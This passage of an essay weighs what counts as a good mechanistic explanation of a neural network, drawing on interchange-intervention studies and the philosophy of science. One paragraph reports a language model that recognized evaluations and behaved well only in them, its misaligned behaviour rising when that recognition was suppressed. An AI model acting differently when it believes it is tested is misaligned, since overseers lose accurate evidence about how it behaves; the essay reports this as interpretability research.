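A perfect score on the chosen inputs is not evidence either, because the researchers chose those inputs because they passed the test. The only result that could have been different is the number of inputs covered. The search also produces a list of inputs rather than a condition like "$x \le 3$", so a reader who meets an input outside the list cannot tell which causal model applies.

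### Finding the scope from pairs of inputs

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a four-step method for extending the list to new inputs. Its senior authors, Icard and Geiger, discussed Jørgensen's puzzle with him.

The researchers begin by choosing a task and keeping only the inputs that the network answers correctly, to separate the failures of the explanation from the failures of the network. But this restriction can conceal a lot. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined four circuits for choosing between two names, one found by hand and three by automatic methods. When GPT-2 small chose the right name, the circuits agreed with it on 97.3% to 99.5% of the texts. When it chose the wrong name, they agreed on only 11.4% to 41.7%. Restoring some of the attention heads that the handmade circuit omits raised its agreement on errors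 from 14.2% to 75.1% on new texts and lowered its agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points, so the omitted heads play a large part in the errors. The restriction is also awkward for a reader to apply, since it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

In the second step, Li and colleagues use DAS or a similar method to pair a high-level variable with a part of the network. A very high IIA may mean that the explanation is already adequate, and a score at chance suggests that the pairing is useless. Their method is meant for the scores in between.

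In the third step, they draw a graph in which every input is a point. They connect two inputs with a line if interchange interventions between them succeed in both directions. The explanation passes every interchange test within a clique, which is a set of inputs that are all connected to each other.

The three-number adder shows what such a graph can look like. The explanation was a two-step model of a one-step network, and an interchange gave the right output only if both inputs had the same $z$. With digits from 0 to 9, the graph of the 1,000 inputs would split into ten separate cliques of 100, one for each value of $z$. The explanation has an IIA of 100% inside each clique, and the cliques together cover every input, but the explanation is still wrong about the network. A researcher who asked what the members of each clique had in common would find $z$, the number that the explanation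 adds at the wrong stage.

Finding the largest clique in a big graph is generally impractical, and a few stray failures can disqualify an otherwise fully connected set. Li and colleagues therefore look for near-cliques, in which at least 98% of the possible lines are present. Their program starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn. It keeps adding the input that leaves the set densest, and stops when the density would fall below 98%. The largest set becomes a "target bucket", and the search can continue on the remaining inputs.

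The threshold allows 99 of the 4,950 pairs in a set of 100 inputs to fail. In principle, one input could fail with all of the other 99 and still belong to the bucket. A high density therefore describes the set as a whole and is not a guarantee for each input.

In the last step, the researchers train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. They can give it either labels that a person would understand, such as a word's position in the text, or features from inside the network. They get these features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If the classifier works on new inputs, the buckets reflect a real difference between inputs rather than an accident of the sample.

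### Entity binding and factual recall

Li and colleagues first tried the full method on a pretrained language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, with an entity-binding task, which requires keeping track of who did what. Each prompt listed ten people, each filling a different container with a liquid, and ended with a question about who had filled one of the containers. Gemma answered more than 98% of the prompts correctly.

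The researchers tested the explanation that Gemma encodes the position of the relevant group in the list and then looks up the person at that position. They replaced the activity at the end of the question, at layer 15, with activity from another prompt. If the explanation is right, Gemma should now name the person at the position that the other prompt's question was about.

Across 512 prompts, the density of the graph was 24%, so the explanation failed for most pairs. The target bucket consisted mainly of prompts about the first three groups or the last one, and most prompts about the six groups in between fell outside it. An earlier study had found that this explanation works better at the ends of the list by comparing the positions by hand, whereas here the graph showed the pattern without that comparison.

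A classifier that used only position produced a simple rule that put the first three groups and the last group in the bucket. On the inputs it selected, IIA was 90% and density was 81%. Density is lower because a line requires success in both directions. A classifier that used internal features did better, with an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%.

This is good evidence for the scoped view, because most swaps between these positions should change Gemma's answer. A high score therefore means the network did what the explanation predicted. But the better of the two classifiers, which uses internal features, gives a less useful condition. A reader can look at the prompt and see whether the question concerns one of the first three groups or the last one. To use the internal features, she has to run Gemma on the prompt and pass its activations through another network before she knows whether the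 explanation applies. Under either condition, she still doesn't know how Gemma answers questions about the middle of the list.

The factual recall task gave a much weaker result. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts about cities, such as "People in Paris speak". They looked for a part of the network that holds a city's language and nothing else about it. Swapping this part between two cities should change the language Llama gives, but not its answers about the continent or time zone. They used a version of DAS trained to meet both requirements.

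On new examples, the IIA was only 14.3%, and the density of the graph was about 10%. But the search found two groups with an IIA of about 98% each. One was mostly English-speaking cities, and the other was mostly Spanish-speaking cities. Cities with other languages had a very low IIA. A classifier that used internal features predicted a new city's group with 90% accuracy.

The 98% score is no evidence that the chosen part of the network holds the language. If both cities are English-speaking, swapping their language should leave the answer as "English", so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. The score shows only that the swap did not disrupt the network. If the part held the language, a swap between an English-speaking city and a Spanish-speaking one would change the answer, but such swaps mostly failed. Requiring both cities to be English-speaking therefore removes every test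 that could have gone against the explanation. Li and colleagues also conclude that the part they found does not represent language in general.

### The logic task and the missing variable

In both of those tasks, nobody knows for certain what the right explanation is. Li and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-2 small on a task with a known formula. Each input contained six tokens, $t_0$ to $t_5$, and the network had to say whether an expression built from three comparisons was true:

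$$o_1 = (t_2 \ne t_4), \quad o_2 = (t_0 \ne t_5), \quad o_3 = (t_1 = t_3)$$

$$o_4 = o_1 \text{ and } o_2, \qquad o_5 = o_4 \text{ or } o_3$$

The network reached 99.7% accuracy. Its training used only inputs and correct answers, so it could have learned another procedure. For example, "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)" has the same truth value in every case.

The researchers deliberately began with a high-level model that was too simple, with the final answer $o_5$ as its only variable. DAS found a feature at layer 7 that seemed to hold this answer before the end of the calculation, with an IIA of about 78%. The graph then split the inputs into two buckets, one where $o_4$ was always false and one where it was always true. The explanation did well within each bucket but badly between them.

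When $o_4$ is false, $o_5$ equals $o_3$, so a feature that tracks only $o_3$ can be mistaken for the full output variable. Suppose the feature holds $o_3$, and an experimenter replaces its value with the value from a source input. The network then combines the base input's $o_4$ with the source input's $o_3$, but the high-level model predicts the source input's $o_5$ as the answer.

| $o_4$ of base | $o_4$ of source | Predicted answer | Network's answer | Match |
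|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | $o_3$ of source | $o_3$ of source | always |
| true | true | true | true | always |
| false | true | true | $o_3$ of source | only if $o_3$ of source is true |
| true | false | $o_3$ of source | true | only if $o_3$ of source is true |

This accounts for the two buckets and comes close to the measured score. Each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ was true half the time. If they vary independently, $o_4$ is true for a quarter of the inputs and differs between base and source in 3/8 of the pairs. In half of those, $o_3$ of the source is false and the test fails. The expected IIA is then 1 − 3/16, or about 81%.

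Like the English-speaking cities, the bucket in which $o_4$ is true is a weak test, because the right answer is always "true" and no swap should change it. In the bucket in which $o_4$ is false, the answer depends on $o_3$, so many of the swaps should change it, and they do. The explanation passes a demanding test there but is still wrong about what the feature holds. The five-variable example shows that this can happen in a model built for the purpose, and here it happened in a network that had learned its own procedure.

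Li and colleagues took the split as a sign that the high-level model lacked a variable, so they added $o_4$ to it rather than keep the explanation and attach the condition "$o_4$ is false". In a new search, they found a nearly perfect match for $o_4$ at another position in layer 7 and a weaker match at layer 5. When they repeated the procedure on the weaker match, $o_1$ was always false in the target bucket, so they split $o_4$ into $o_1$ and $o_2$. They conclude that the network uses the original formula and not the equivalent one, which has no step that computes $o_4$.

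Here Li and colleagues concede a central point to Jørgensen. If a stated scope were enough for a good mechanistic explanation, their first explanation would have needed no repair, because it already did well wherever its condition held. By repairing it, they accept that an explanation can predict correctly and pass interventions throughout its scope and still misdescribe the network. They do not concede that such explanations are worthless. They learned where to look from the restricted success, and the condition they would have had to attach contained the missing variable.

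The method has not yet produced such a repair for a pretrained language model. For Gemma, Li and colleagues know where the positional explanation holds, but they did not add a variable to explain the middle of the list. They acknowledge that most of the explanations they tested have a single variable, and that large buckets may be hard to find when several variables interact. A stated scope may therefore be the best anyone can offer for now, but by Li and colleagues' own reasoning, it shows where the explanation is unfinished.

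## The view that an explanation must describe the actual mechanism

Jørgensen holds that the $X_2$ alignment is not a good explanation, even though it makes correct predictions under a stated condition, because it misdescribes how the output comes about. Philosophers of science in the twentieth century similarly disagreed about whether deriving an event from a true generalization is enough to explain it.

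### Derivation from laws

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that it is enough if the generalization is a law of nature. On their account, an explanation is a valid argument. Its premises are general laws, $L_1$ to $L_m$, and particular circumstances, $C_1$ to $C_k$, and its conclusion is the event $E$:

$$L_1, \ldots, L_m,\; C_1, \ldots, C_k \;\vdash\; E$$

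The symbol ⊢ means that the conclusion follows logically. The premises must be true, and the conclusion must not follow without the laws. A prediction has the same form as an explanation, but we draw the conclusion before the event instead of after it.

An explanation with a scope condition comes close to Hempel and Oppenheim's pattern. "Whenever $x_1 = x_2$, the output equals $x_2$" is always true of the five-variable model. If both inputs are 1, it follows that the output is 1. Anyone who accepts their account has little reason to ask for more.

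The account ran into counterexamples. *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (Craver, 2006) uses several of them to argue that something can predict a phenomenon without explaining it. A barometer predicts sunny weather but does not explain it, since air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. Similarly, a rooster's daily rhythm predicts the sunrise without explaining it. The input $X_2$ is like the barometer, because its value matches the output only while it agrees with the real cause.

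A well-known example about a flagpole shows that explanation has a direction. When the sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, a pole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s = h / \tan\theta$. One can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height and the angle, or the pole's height from the shadow's length and the angle, as $h = s \tan\theta$. Both derivations use the same law, but only the first is an explanation, because the pole causes the shadow and not the other way around.

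Ptolemy's astronomy shows that a model can predict in great detail and still not explain. It builds the path of each planet from circles that move on other circles, and it gives the planet's place in the night sky. As Craver says, nobody believes that these circles explain why the planets move. He makes the same point about Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off:

$$\lambda = 3645.6 \cdot \frac{n^2}{n^2 - 4}$$

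With $n$ = 3, the formula gives 6,562 ångströms, which is hydrogen's red line. It gives no reason why hydrogen has a line there.

Craver admits that such examples can't settle the matter, because a critic may insist that Ptolemy's model does explain the planets' motion. He therefore adds the philosopher James Woodward's practical argument that explanations let people answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, and so give them more control.

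His evidence includes experiments in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When the researcher, Daniel Povinelli, turned the tube over so that the trap no longer mattered, they kept following the same rule, apparently because they did not know why it had worked.

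According to this argument, knowing the mechanism is valuable because circumstances may change. Someone who is sure that $x_1$ and $x_2$ will never differ can therefore reply that she has no use for the extra answers.

### The model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that such a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements map plausibly onto elements of the mechanism. They call this the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. It has two clauses:

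- (a) Each variable in the model corresponds to something in the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon, which may be a component, an activity, a property or a feature of the mechanism's organization.
- (b) Each dependency between variables, whether mathematical or not, corresponds to a causal relation among the components of that mechanism.

The $X_2$ alignment violates clause (b). Its variables $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ correspond to $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_5$, which all exist in the low-level model. The dependency of $Y_3$ on $Y_2$ corresponds to a causal relation, because $X_5$ copies $X_3$. But the dependency of $Y_2$ on $Y_1$ corresponds to no causal relation, because $X_2$ has no effect on $X_3$. A strict reader might add that the alignment also violates clause (a), since without that causal relation $X_2$ plays no part in producing the output and so is not a component of the mechanism.

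A description that treats the two inputs as a single pair satisfies both clauses, because the pair does affect $X_3$. It is less specific than the $X_1$ alignment but contains no false dependency. The requirement therefore allows this careful wording, which a defender of scoped explanations might choose, and excludes only the claim that $X_2$ is the source.

### How-possibly and how-actually models

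Craver distinguishes explanations by how well they fit the real mechanism. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, whether or not they exist in the system. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce the phenomenon. How-plausibly models fall between these two and are more or less consistent with what researchers know about the parts.

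Under the $X_2$ alignment, the chain is a how-possibly model. A system in which $X_3$ copied $X_2$ would give the right output on (0, 0) and (1, 1), but this system is not built that way. Under the $X_1$ alignment, the same chain is a how-actually model, although it leaves out $X_4$. Weiskopf (2011) points out in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* that nobody can tell where a model falls between how-possibly and how-actually just by looking at it. The chain is an example, because its equations are identical under both alignments.

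Craver's main case is the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. In it, the flow of sodium through the cell's membrane is proportional to $m^3h$, where $m$ and $h$ change with voltage and time. One can read $m^3h$ as the probability that sodium can pass, which requires three particles to be in position and no blocking particle to be attached. Each of the three is in position with probability $m$, and $h$ is the probability that no blocking particle is attached.

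Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture in mind but declined to claim that it was correct. They wrote that equations "of very different form" would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well. They could have used one variable for sodium, but chose two because that made the curves easier to fit. Researchers later found that proteins in the membrane form channels for particular ions, and that these channels open and close as the proteins change shape. Craver holds that the model became an explanation of the action potential only with that discovery, although Hodgkin and Huxley's background knowledge about ions and membranes had already supplied a partial one.

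The equation also correctly predicted the effects of various experimental interventions, so it did more than match outputs. Even so, Craver classes the particle picture as a how-possibly explanation. The case closely parallels the $X_2$ alignment, which passes every test on $Y_2$ with equal inputs.

Craver also argues that unusual conditions matter to an explanation. To understand the action potential, neuroscientists have to know what happens when a poison blocks the sodium channels, or when laboratory equipment holds the voltage fixed, although the second never happens in a living animal. By the same reasoning, forcing $X_1$ to change alone reveals something about the mechanism even if $x_1 = x_2$ in all natural data, so a how-actually model has to get the result right.

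### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction for neural networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal mechanisms. They say a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", the idealized explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. The more closely a researcher's explanation matches the ur-explanation, the more faithful it is.

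Proponents of this view want explanations that trace a continuous causal chain, which a general law does not provide. "The rod expands because all metals expand when heated" derives the event from a law, as Hempel and Oppenheim required. A mechanistic explanation would add that heat makes the atoms vibrate more and move farther apart on average.

Their formal definition compares the activations $\mathbf{s}_i$ that an explanation $E$ predicts at each layer $i$ with the activations $\mathbf{x}_i$ that the network $M$ actually has. $E$ is explanatorily faithful to $M$ over a data distribution $D$ to the extent that $\mathbf{s}_i$ matches $\mathbf{x}_i$ at every layer for inputs in $D$.

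This definition is weaker than the idea behind it. Suppose we replace the rule $X_3 = X_1$ in the five-variable model with $X_3 = X_2$ and keep the other rules. Both sets of rules give 0 for every variable on (0, 0) and 1 for every variable on (1, 1). If $D$ contains only these two inputs, the false rules match every activation exactly and count as perfectly faithful.

Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the causal structure of the explanation to match that of the network at each stage. That version excludes the false rule because it covers what each value depends on as well as the value itself. A score for explanatory faithfulness that only compares activations on ordinary runs can't show whether $X_3$ copies $X_1$ or $X_2$ when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal.

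The two authors also argue that a network has only one ur-explanation. They draw on the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories with new phenomena would be a miracle if the theories were not at least approximately true. But the true and false rules are equally successful on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Either rule could show the kind of new success the argument relies on only in a test that gives the two inputs different values.

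### Which alignment maps support an explanation

Even when the dependencies in a high-level model are clear, researchers may be able to use an alignment map to find them in a system that seems to work differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, which can be either "same" or "different". Two diamonds match two smiling faces, and two different shapes match two different faces.

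A natural procedure compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. With binary inputs $A_1$ to $A_4$, and with square brackets that give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, the procedure is:

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

Geiger and colleagues compare it with a system that computes its answer from all four inputs in one step:

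$$D_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[A_1 = A_2] = [A_3 = A_4]\big], \qquad C = D_2$$

In this second system, $D_2$ already holds the answer, and $D_1$ affects nothing. No variable holds the result for the second pair, but an observer can recover it by checking whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. For example, if the first pair is the same and the second is different, then $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, which gives the correct value of 0 for $B_2$.

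Interventions on the natural procedure also have counterparts in the second system, but these are complicated. To imitate setting $B_1$ to 1, an experimenter sets $D_1$ to 1 and also replaces the rule for $D_2$ with $[A_3 = A_4]$. Such operations let her control the second system exactly as if it had the variables $B_1$ and $B_2$.

Geiger and colleagues call this re-description of the low-level variables a translation. In their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. Some translation is necessary for real networks because they spread information over many activations. In a network that had learned the task with pairs, researchers found no group of activations that directly matched the intermediate variables. They found a match after rotating the activation space, a linear operation.

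If every translation counts, however, the definition rules out almost nothing. Geiger and colleagues cite a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) about networks that solve a task, are large enough and have layers that roughly preserve the information they receive. For any algorithm for the task, some translation makes such a network an implementation of that algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues keep the permissive definition of implementation but deny that every implementation provides a good explanation. They think people hesitate to attribute the natural procedure to the second system because that procedure would explain the system's success poorly. A good explanation should help people predict what a system will do on new inputs and after further training, often on tasks that nobody has fully defined.

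This aim limits the alignment map. The parts it picks out should be "native to how the system works", so that new inputs reach them in the right way. For example, a child who uses one internal state to compare faces should be able to use the same state to compare arrows. The preference for linear maps has a partly similar reason, since later parts of a network can easily read information in linear form. But Geiger and colleagues do not require linearity. They cite small networks with clearly non-linear representations, and they expect the right limits to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

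The $X_2$ alignment passes any limit of this kind, because its map only reads off one variable's value. It goes wrong on new inputs such as (1, 0). Geiger and colleagues also concede that, for one exactly specified behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more anyone could demand than a causal abstraction under some translation. If a system's two inputs could only change together, this concession would support the commenter who proposed the condition "x1 = x2", not Jørgensen. The alignment would still fail Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because $X_2$ has no effect on $X_3$ whether or not anyone wants to use the system elsewhere.

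### How much of the mechanism has to match

Craver holds that some simplifications do not make an explanation worse, even if it must describe the actual mechanism. A description of everything relevant would be unwieldy and overwhelm human readers, and he doubts that many mechanistic models come close to one. For a neural network, such a description would differ little from the full list of its weights. In his view, the question someone asks determines how much detail is enough, but whether a particular detail is relevant to that question is an objective fact.

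Under the mapping requirement, everything in the model must correspond to something in the mechanism, but the model may omit parts of the mechanism. The chain therefore meets the requirement under the $X_1$ alignment, where it only omits $X_4$, but violates it under the $X_2$ alignment, where it adds a dependency that does not exist.

Omissions can still mislead if readers do not notice them. Craver warns about "filler terms" such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can stand in for an activity that nobody has described. These terms are harmless as reminders of work to be done, but they give an illusion of understanding if people forget that they are provisional. For example, saying that part of a language model "detects" a repeated name does not explain how it detects it.

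Weak dependencies are harder to deal with than missing parts. Suppose $X_3 = 0.99X_1 + 0.01X_2$. The statement "$X_3$ copies $X_1$" is slightly false, but most people would still prefer it to "$X_3$ copies $X_2$". In the earlier network for logical AND, weak influences like this made some interchange tests fail. The size below which an explanation may ignore an influence therefore depends on what the influence can change.

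Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that there is no single answer. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants guarantees about a critical system may need a finer description than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. The required degree of match therefore depends on the purpose, but an explanation can still include a dependency that is wrong for any purpose. In the original five-variable model, the influence of $X_2$ on $X_3$ is exactly zero, so if an explanation claims such an influence, a finer scale only makes the error clearer.

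Some philosophers go further and deny that more mechanistic detail always improves an explanation. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) objects to Kaplan and Craver's claim that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. As Ross reads them, they also hold that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. Her counterexample is a mathematical model that she classes as a minimal model. Minimal models leave out the details that differ between systems in order to explain why the systems behave alike.

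This is a reasonable objection to a theory of all explanation. If several networks with different weights make the same mistake, the weights of any one of them may not explain what they have in common. But a mechanistic explanation in the sense used here shows how one particular network gets from its input to its output, and a false account of that network's dependencies does not show this.

*Modeling and the Autonomy of Psychology*, a post on a philosophy blog, offers a related defence of psychological models, arguing that they can accurately describe how a mind is organized, and explain its behaviour, without any mapping to the brain. Researchers could likewise describe a network's algorithm before they know which activations carry it out. This would relax the demand for an alignment map, but the post still requires a model to describe the mind's organization accurately. A claim that the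 output depends on $X_2$ would fail by that standard too.

### Accounts that are right about the mechanism and wrong about some outputs

If an explanation correctly describes the mechanism on a given input, it must also predict the correct output on that input. This requirement applies to each input separately, so an explanation can be right about the mechanism on most inputs and wrong about the output on a few.

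Suppose the five-variable model has an additional input, $R$, which is 1 for one input in a thousand and reverses the output:

$$X_5 = \begin{cases} X_3 & \text{if } R = 0 \\ 1 - X_3 & \text{if } R = 1 \end{cases}$$

As before, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. One researcher finds the path from $X_1$ through $X_3$ to the output but misses $R$. Another finds that $R$ reverses the output but thinks $X_3$ copies $X_2$.

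| Account | Correct outputs | Description of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ through $X_3$ to the output | 99.9% | Leaves out $R$ |
| $X_2$ through $X_3$ to the output, reversed if $R$ = 1 | 100% | Names the wrong source on every input |

Ranking the two accounts by their predictions favors the one with the wrong source. The other account is incomplete, but it contains no false dependency as long as the researcher presents it as the main pathway and not as the whole mechanism. The circuits for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small are similarly incomplete, since they usually fail to reproduce the model's errors.

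Craver would not call the first account complete. He requires a mechanistic explanation to account fully for the phenomenon, including the conditions that change or prevent it, and $R$ is such a condition. By this standard, a complete explanation must predict correctly on every input, but a partial one can be true without doing so. Prediction errors are still evidence against a partial account. If it failed on 40% of inputs, nobody could reasonably call the pathway it describes the main one.

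An explanation can miss a pathway and still predict correctly. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), methods that change part of a network and look for an effect can miss causes when several are each enough to produce the same result. Suppose two variables both copy $X_1$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. On an input with $x_1$ = 1, forcing one variable to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is still 1. A researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. If she finds only one, her explanation will predict every output correctly when no variable is forced, but it will leave out half of the mechanism.

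Geiger and colleagues discuss a case in which an account that makes a wrong prediction may be the better explanation. A network follows the natural procedure for comparing pairs, except that it treats two particular objects as the same when they are different, and so gives the wrong answer. An exact high-level model would include this exception as one of its rules, so it would predict every output and leave no error to explain. The natural procedure would mispredict that one case, but it would let researchers say that the network misrepresents the two objects, which may help to explain the error.

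By their definition, the network strictly implements only the exact model. They give two possible reasons to prefer the natural procedure anyway. First, the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the natural procedure a standard the network is moving towards. Second, the natural procedure is simpler, and habitually ascribing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions in general. The second reason is about how useful the explanation is, which we cannot determine from the network's present dependencies.

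## The view that an explanation need only be useful

Pragmatists judge an explanation of a neural network by whether it helps someone predict or change the network's behaviour for the purpose at hand. They think that also asking for the one true mechanism adds nothing anyone can test. They therefore see little need for identifiability, the property that a set of criteria, under stated assumptions, admits only one explanation. If two explanations both serve the purpose, pragmatists accept either. In the exchange about "x1 = x2", a pragmatist would ask Jørgensen what he wants to use the chain for.

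*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda published in December 2025, explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a practical goal and a "proxy task", a measurable task that tracks progress towards the goal. It starts with the simplest methods and adds complexity only when they fail. It wants to judge reverse-engineering by the same kind of results, and does not call it useless.

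The team's main example is Anthropic's language model Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because it had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team writes that "Partial understanding sufficed", although the researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete.

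The team's own work on sparse autoencoders had gone less well. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and improved how accurately a few active features could reproduce a network's activations, but could not tell what the better scores were useful for. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data. That prediction turned out to be largely false.

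Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, connect the view that an explanation need only be useful with the pragmatist philosophers William James and John Dewey. For a pragmatist, two theories are equivalent if they yield the same predictions and interventions, whatever else they claim about the world. Joshi and colleagues distinguish instrumental adequacy, which means an explanation serves its purpose, from ontological faithfulness, which means it describes what is really there. A researcher who reports a "deception feature" often claims faithfulness but has shown only adequacy. They also warn that pragmatism can become an excuse for succeeding at easy tasks and avoiding hard ones.

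An explanation can be adequate for one purpose and useless for another. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding by Elazar and colleagues (2021) that how well a probe reads a property does not correlate with how much the network relies on that property. A good probe may therefore be enough for monitoring a network but not for changing it.

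The $X_2$ alignment has the same limitation. It predicts the output as long as the inputs are equal, but an experimenter cannot change the output by changing $X_2$ alone.

### Constructive empiricism

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a position he called constructive empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes him: "Science aims to give us theories which are empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if its claims about observable things and events are true. Scientists who accept a theory commit themselves to working with it, but they need not believe its claims about unobservable things. Van Fraassen favors this caution because believing that a theory is true risks more than believing that it is empirically adequate.

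Joshi and colleagues apply constructive empiricism to sparse autoencoders. On this view, a researcher can use the features an autoencoder finds to predict and control a network without claiming that they are the network's real concepts.

The position gives less support to the $X_2$ alignment. Van Fraassen takes theories literally, so he would agree that "$X_3$ copies $X_2$" is either true or false. He could only deny that anyone has to believe it. Withholding belief makes sense for electrons, but less so for a weight that an engineer can read and change. However, van Fraassen counts something as observable only if people can perceive it unaided, so a strict follower might call the weight unobservable because the engineer needs a computer to read it.

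Empirical adequacy also requires more than success so far, because it covers all actual observable phenomena, including future ones and those that nobody will ever observe. Gideon Rosen, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the evidence available now cannot favour "adequate to all phenomena" over "adequate to everything observed so far". If the input (1, 0) ever occurs, the $X_2$ alignment is already inadequate today, so a constructive empiricist who accepts it is assuming that the two inputs will never differ.

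### Compatible and conflicting explanations

Several explanations of one network can all be true. For example, the one-step and two-step models of addition both fit the two-step network, at different levels of detail. Explanations can also describe the same structure in different terms. Joshi and colleagues compare this to coordinates, where one can locate a point by its horizontal and vertical distances or by its distance and angle from the origin. Choosing between such descriptions by convenience does no harm.

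Explanations conflict if they attribute the same behaviour to incompatible causal routes. The two alignments of the chain conflict because each allows $X_3$ to depend on only one input, and that input differs between them. A network in which $X_3$ depended on both inputs would not reconcile the two alignments, since each would then be incomplete.

Such conflicts also occur in research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams studied how a network performs group multiplication, a generalization of ordinary multiplication. Both teams' explanations seemed valid, but the mechanisms they described were inconsistent.

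A single run on (1, 0) settles the dispute about the chain, so a pragmatist cannot dismiss such disputes as idle on the grounds that no test can settle them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Whether two explanations are equivalent in practice therefore depends on what people can do to the system, and people can do a great deal to a neural network. The pragmatist can still make the weaker claim that the difference does not matter for the purpose at hand.

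Sometimes even a purely practical purpose requires knowing what actually caused a result. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the rate could have risen to 8% because the model no longer recognized the tests, or because the subtraction disturbed something else. Both explanations fit the number, but only the first would make 8% a reasonable estimate of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work.

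### Choosing by explanatory virtues

If two explanations predict the available data equally well, researchers can compare their other qualities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such qualities from four traditions in the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues. They define a virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, and they argue in their companion paper that an explanation's faithfulness to a network is well defined, so they are not pragmatists. They treat success at practical tasks as only one form of one virtue, fruitfulness.

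They give most of the virtues a formula. With $E$ for the explanation, $\mathbf{x}_T$ for the data available when someone devised it and $\mathbf{x}_I$ for data that became available later, two of them are:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E), \qquad \text{fruitfulness} = P(\mathbf{x}_I \mid E)$$

Einstein's general relativity was fruitful because it predicted how much the sun would bend starlight before astronomers measured the effect in 1919.

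An explanation scores higher on precision if it makes narrow predictions that could easily turn out wrong, and on unification if it connects observations that seemed unrelated. Consistency means having no contradictions, and nomologicity means appealing to general laws. Simplicity can be measured by the number of entities in the explanation (parsimony), the length of its description (conciseness) or the length of the shortest program that could generate it (complexity).

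The physicist David Deutsch contributed the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express it with a score, where $k(E)$ is a measure of complexity:

$$hv(E) = \log P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Deutsch's example of an easily varied explanation is the Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. Someone could replace the characters and keep every prediction. Explaining winter by the tilt of the Earth's axis does not allow this, because each detail affects the predictions.

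Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. The table compares the two alignments of the five-variable example on these three virtues and on accuracy. The available data are the ordinary runs on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and $k$ is the complexity of the chain.

| Virtue | $X_1$ alignment | $X_2$ alignment |
|---|---|---|
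| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Parsimony | 3 variables | 3 variables |
| Complexity | $k$ | $k$ |
| Hard-to-vary score | $-k$ | $-k$ |
| Fruitfulness if all later inputs are equal | 1 | 1 |
| Fruitfulness if some later inputs are unequal | 1 | 0 |

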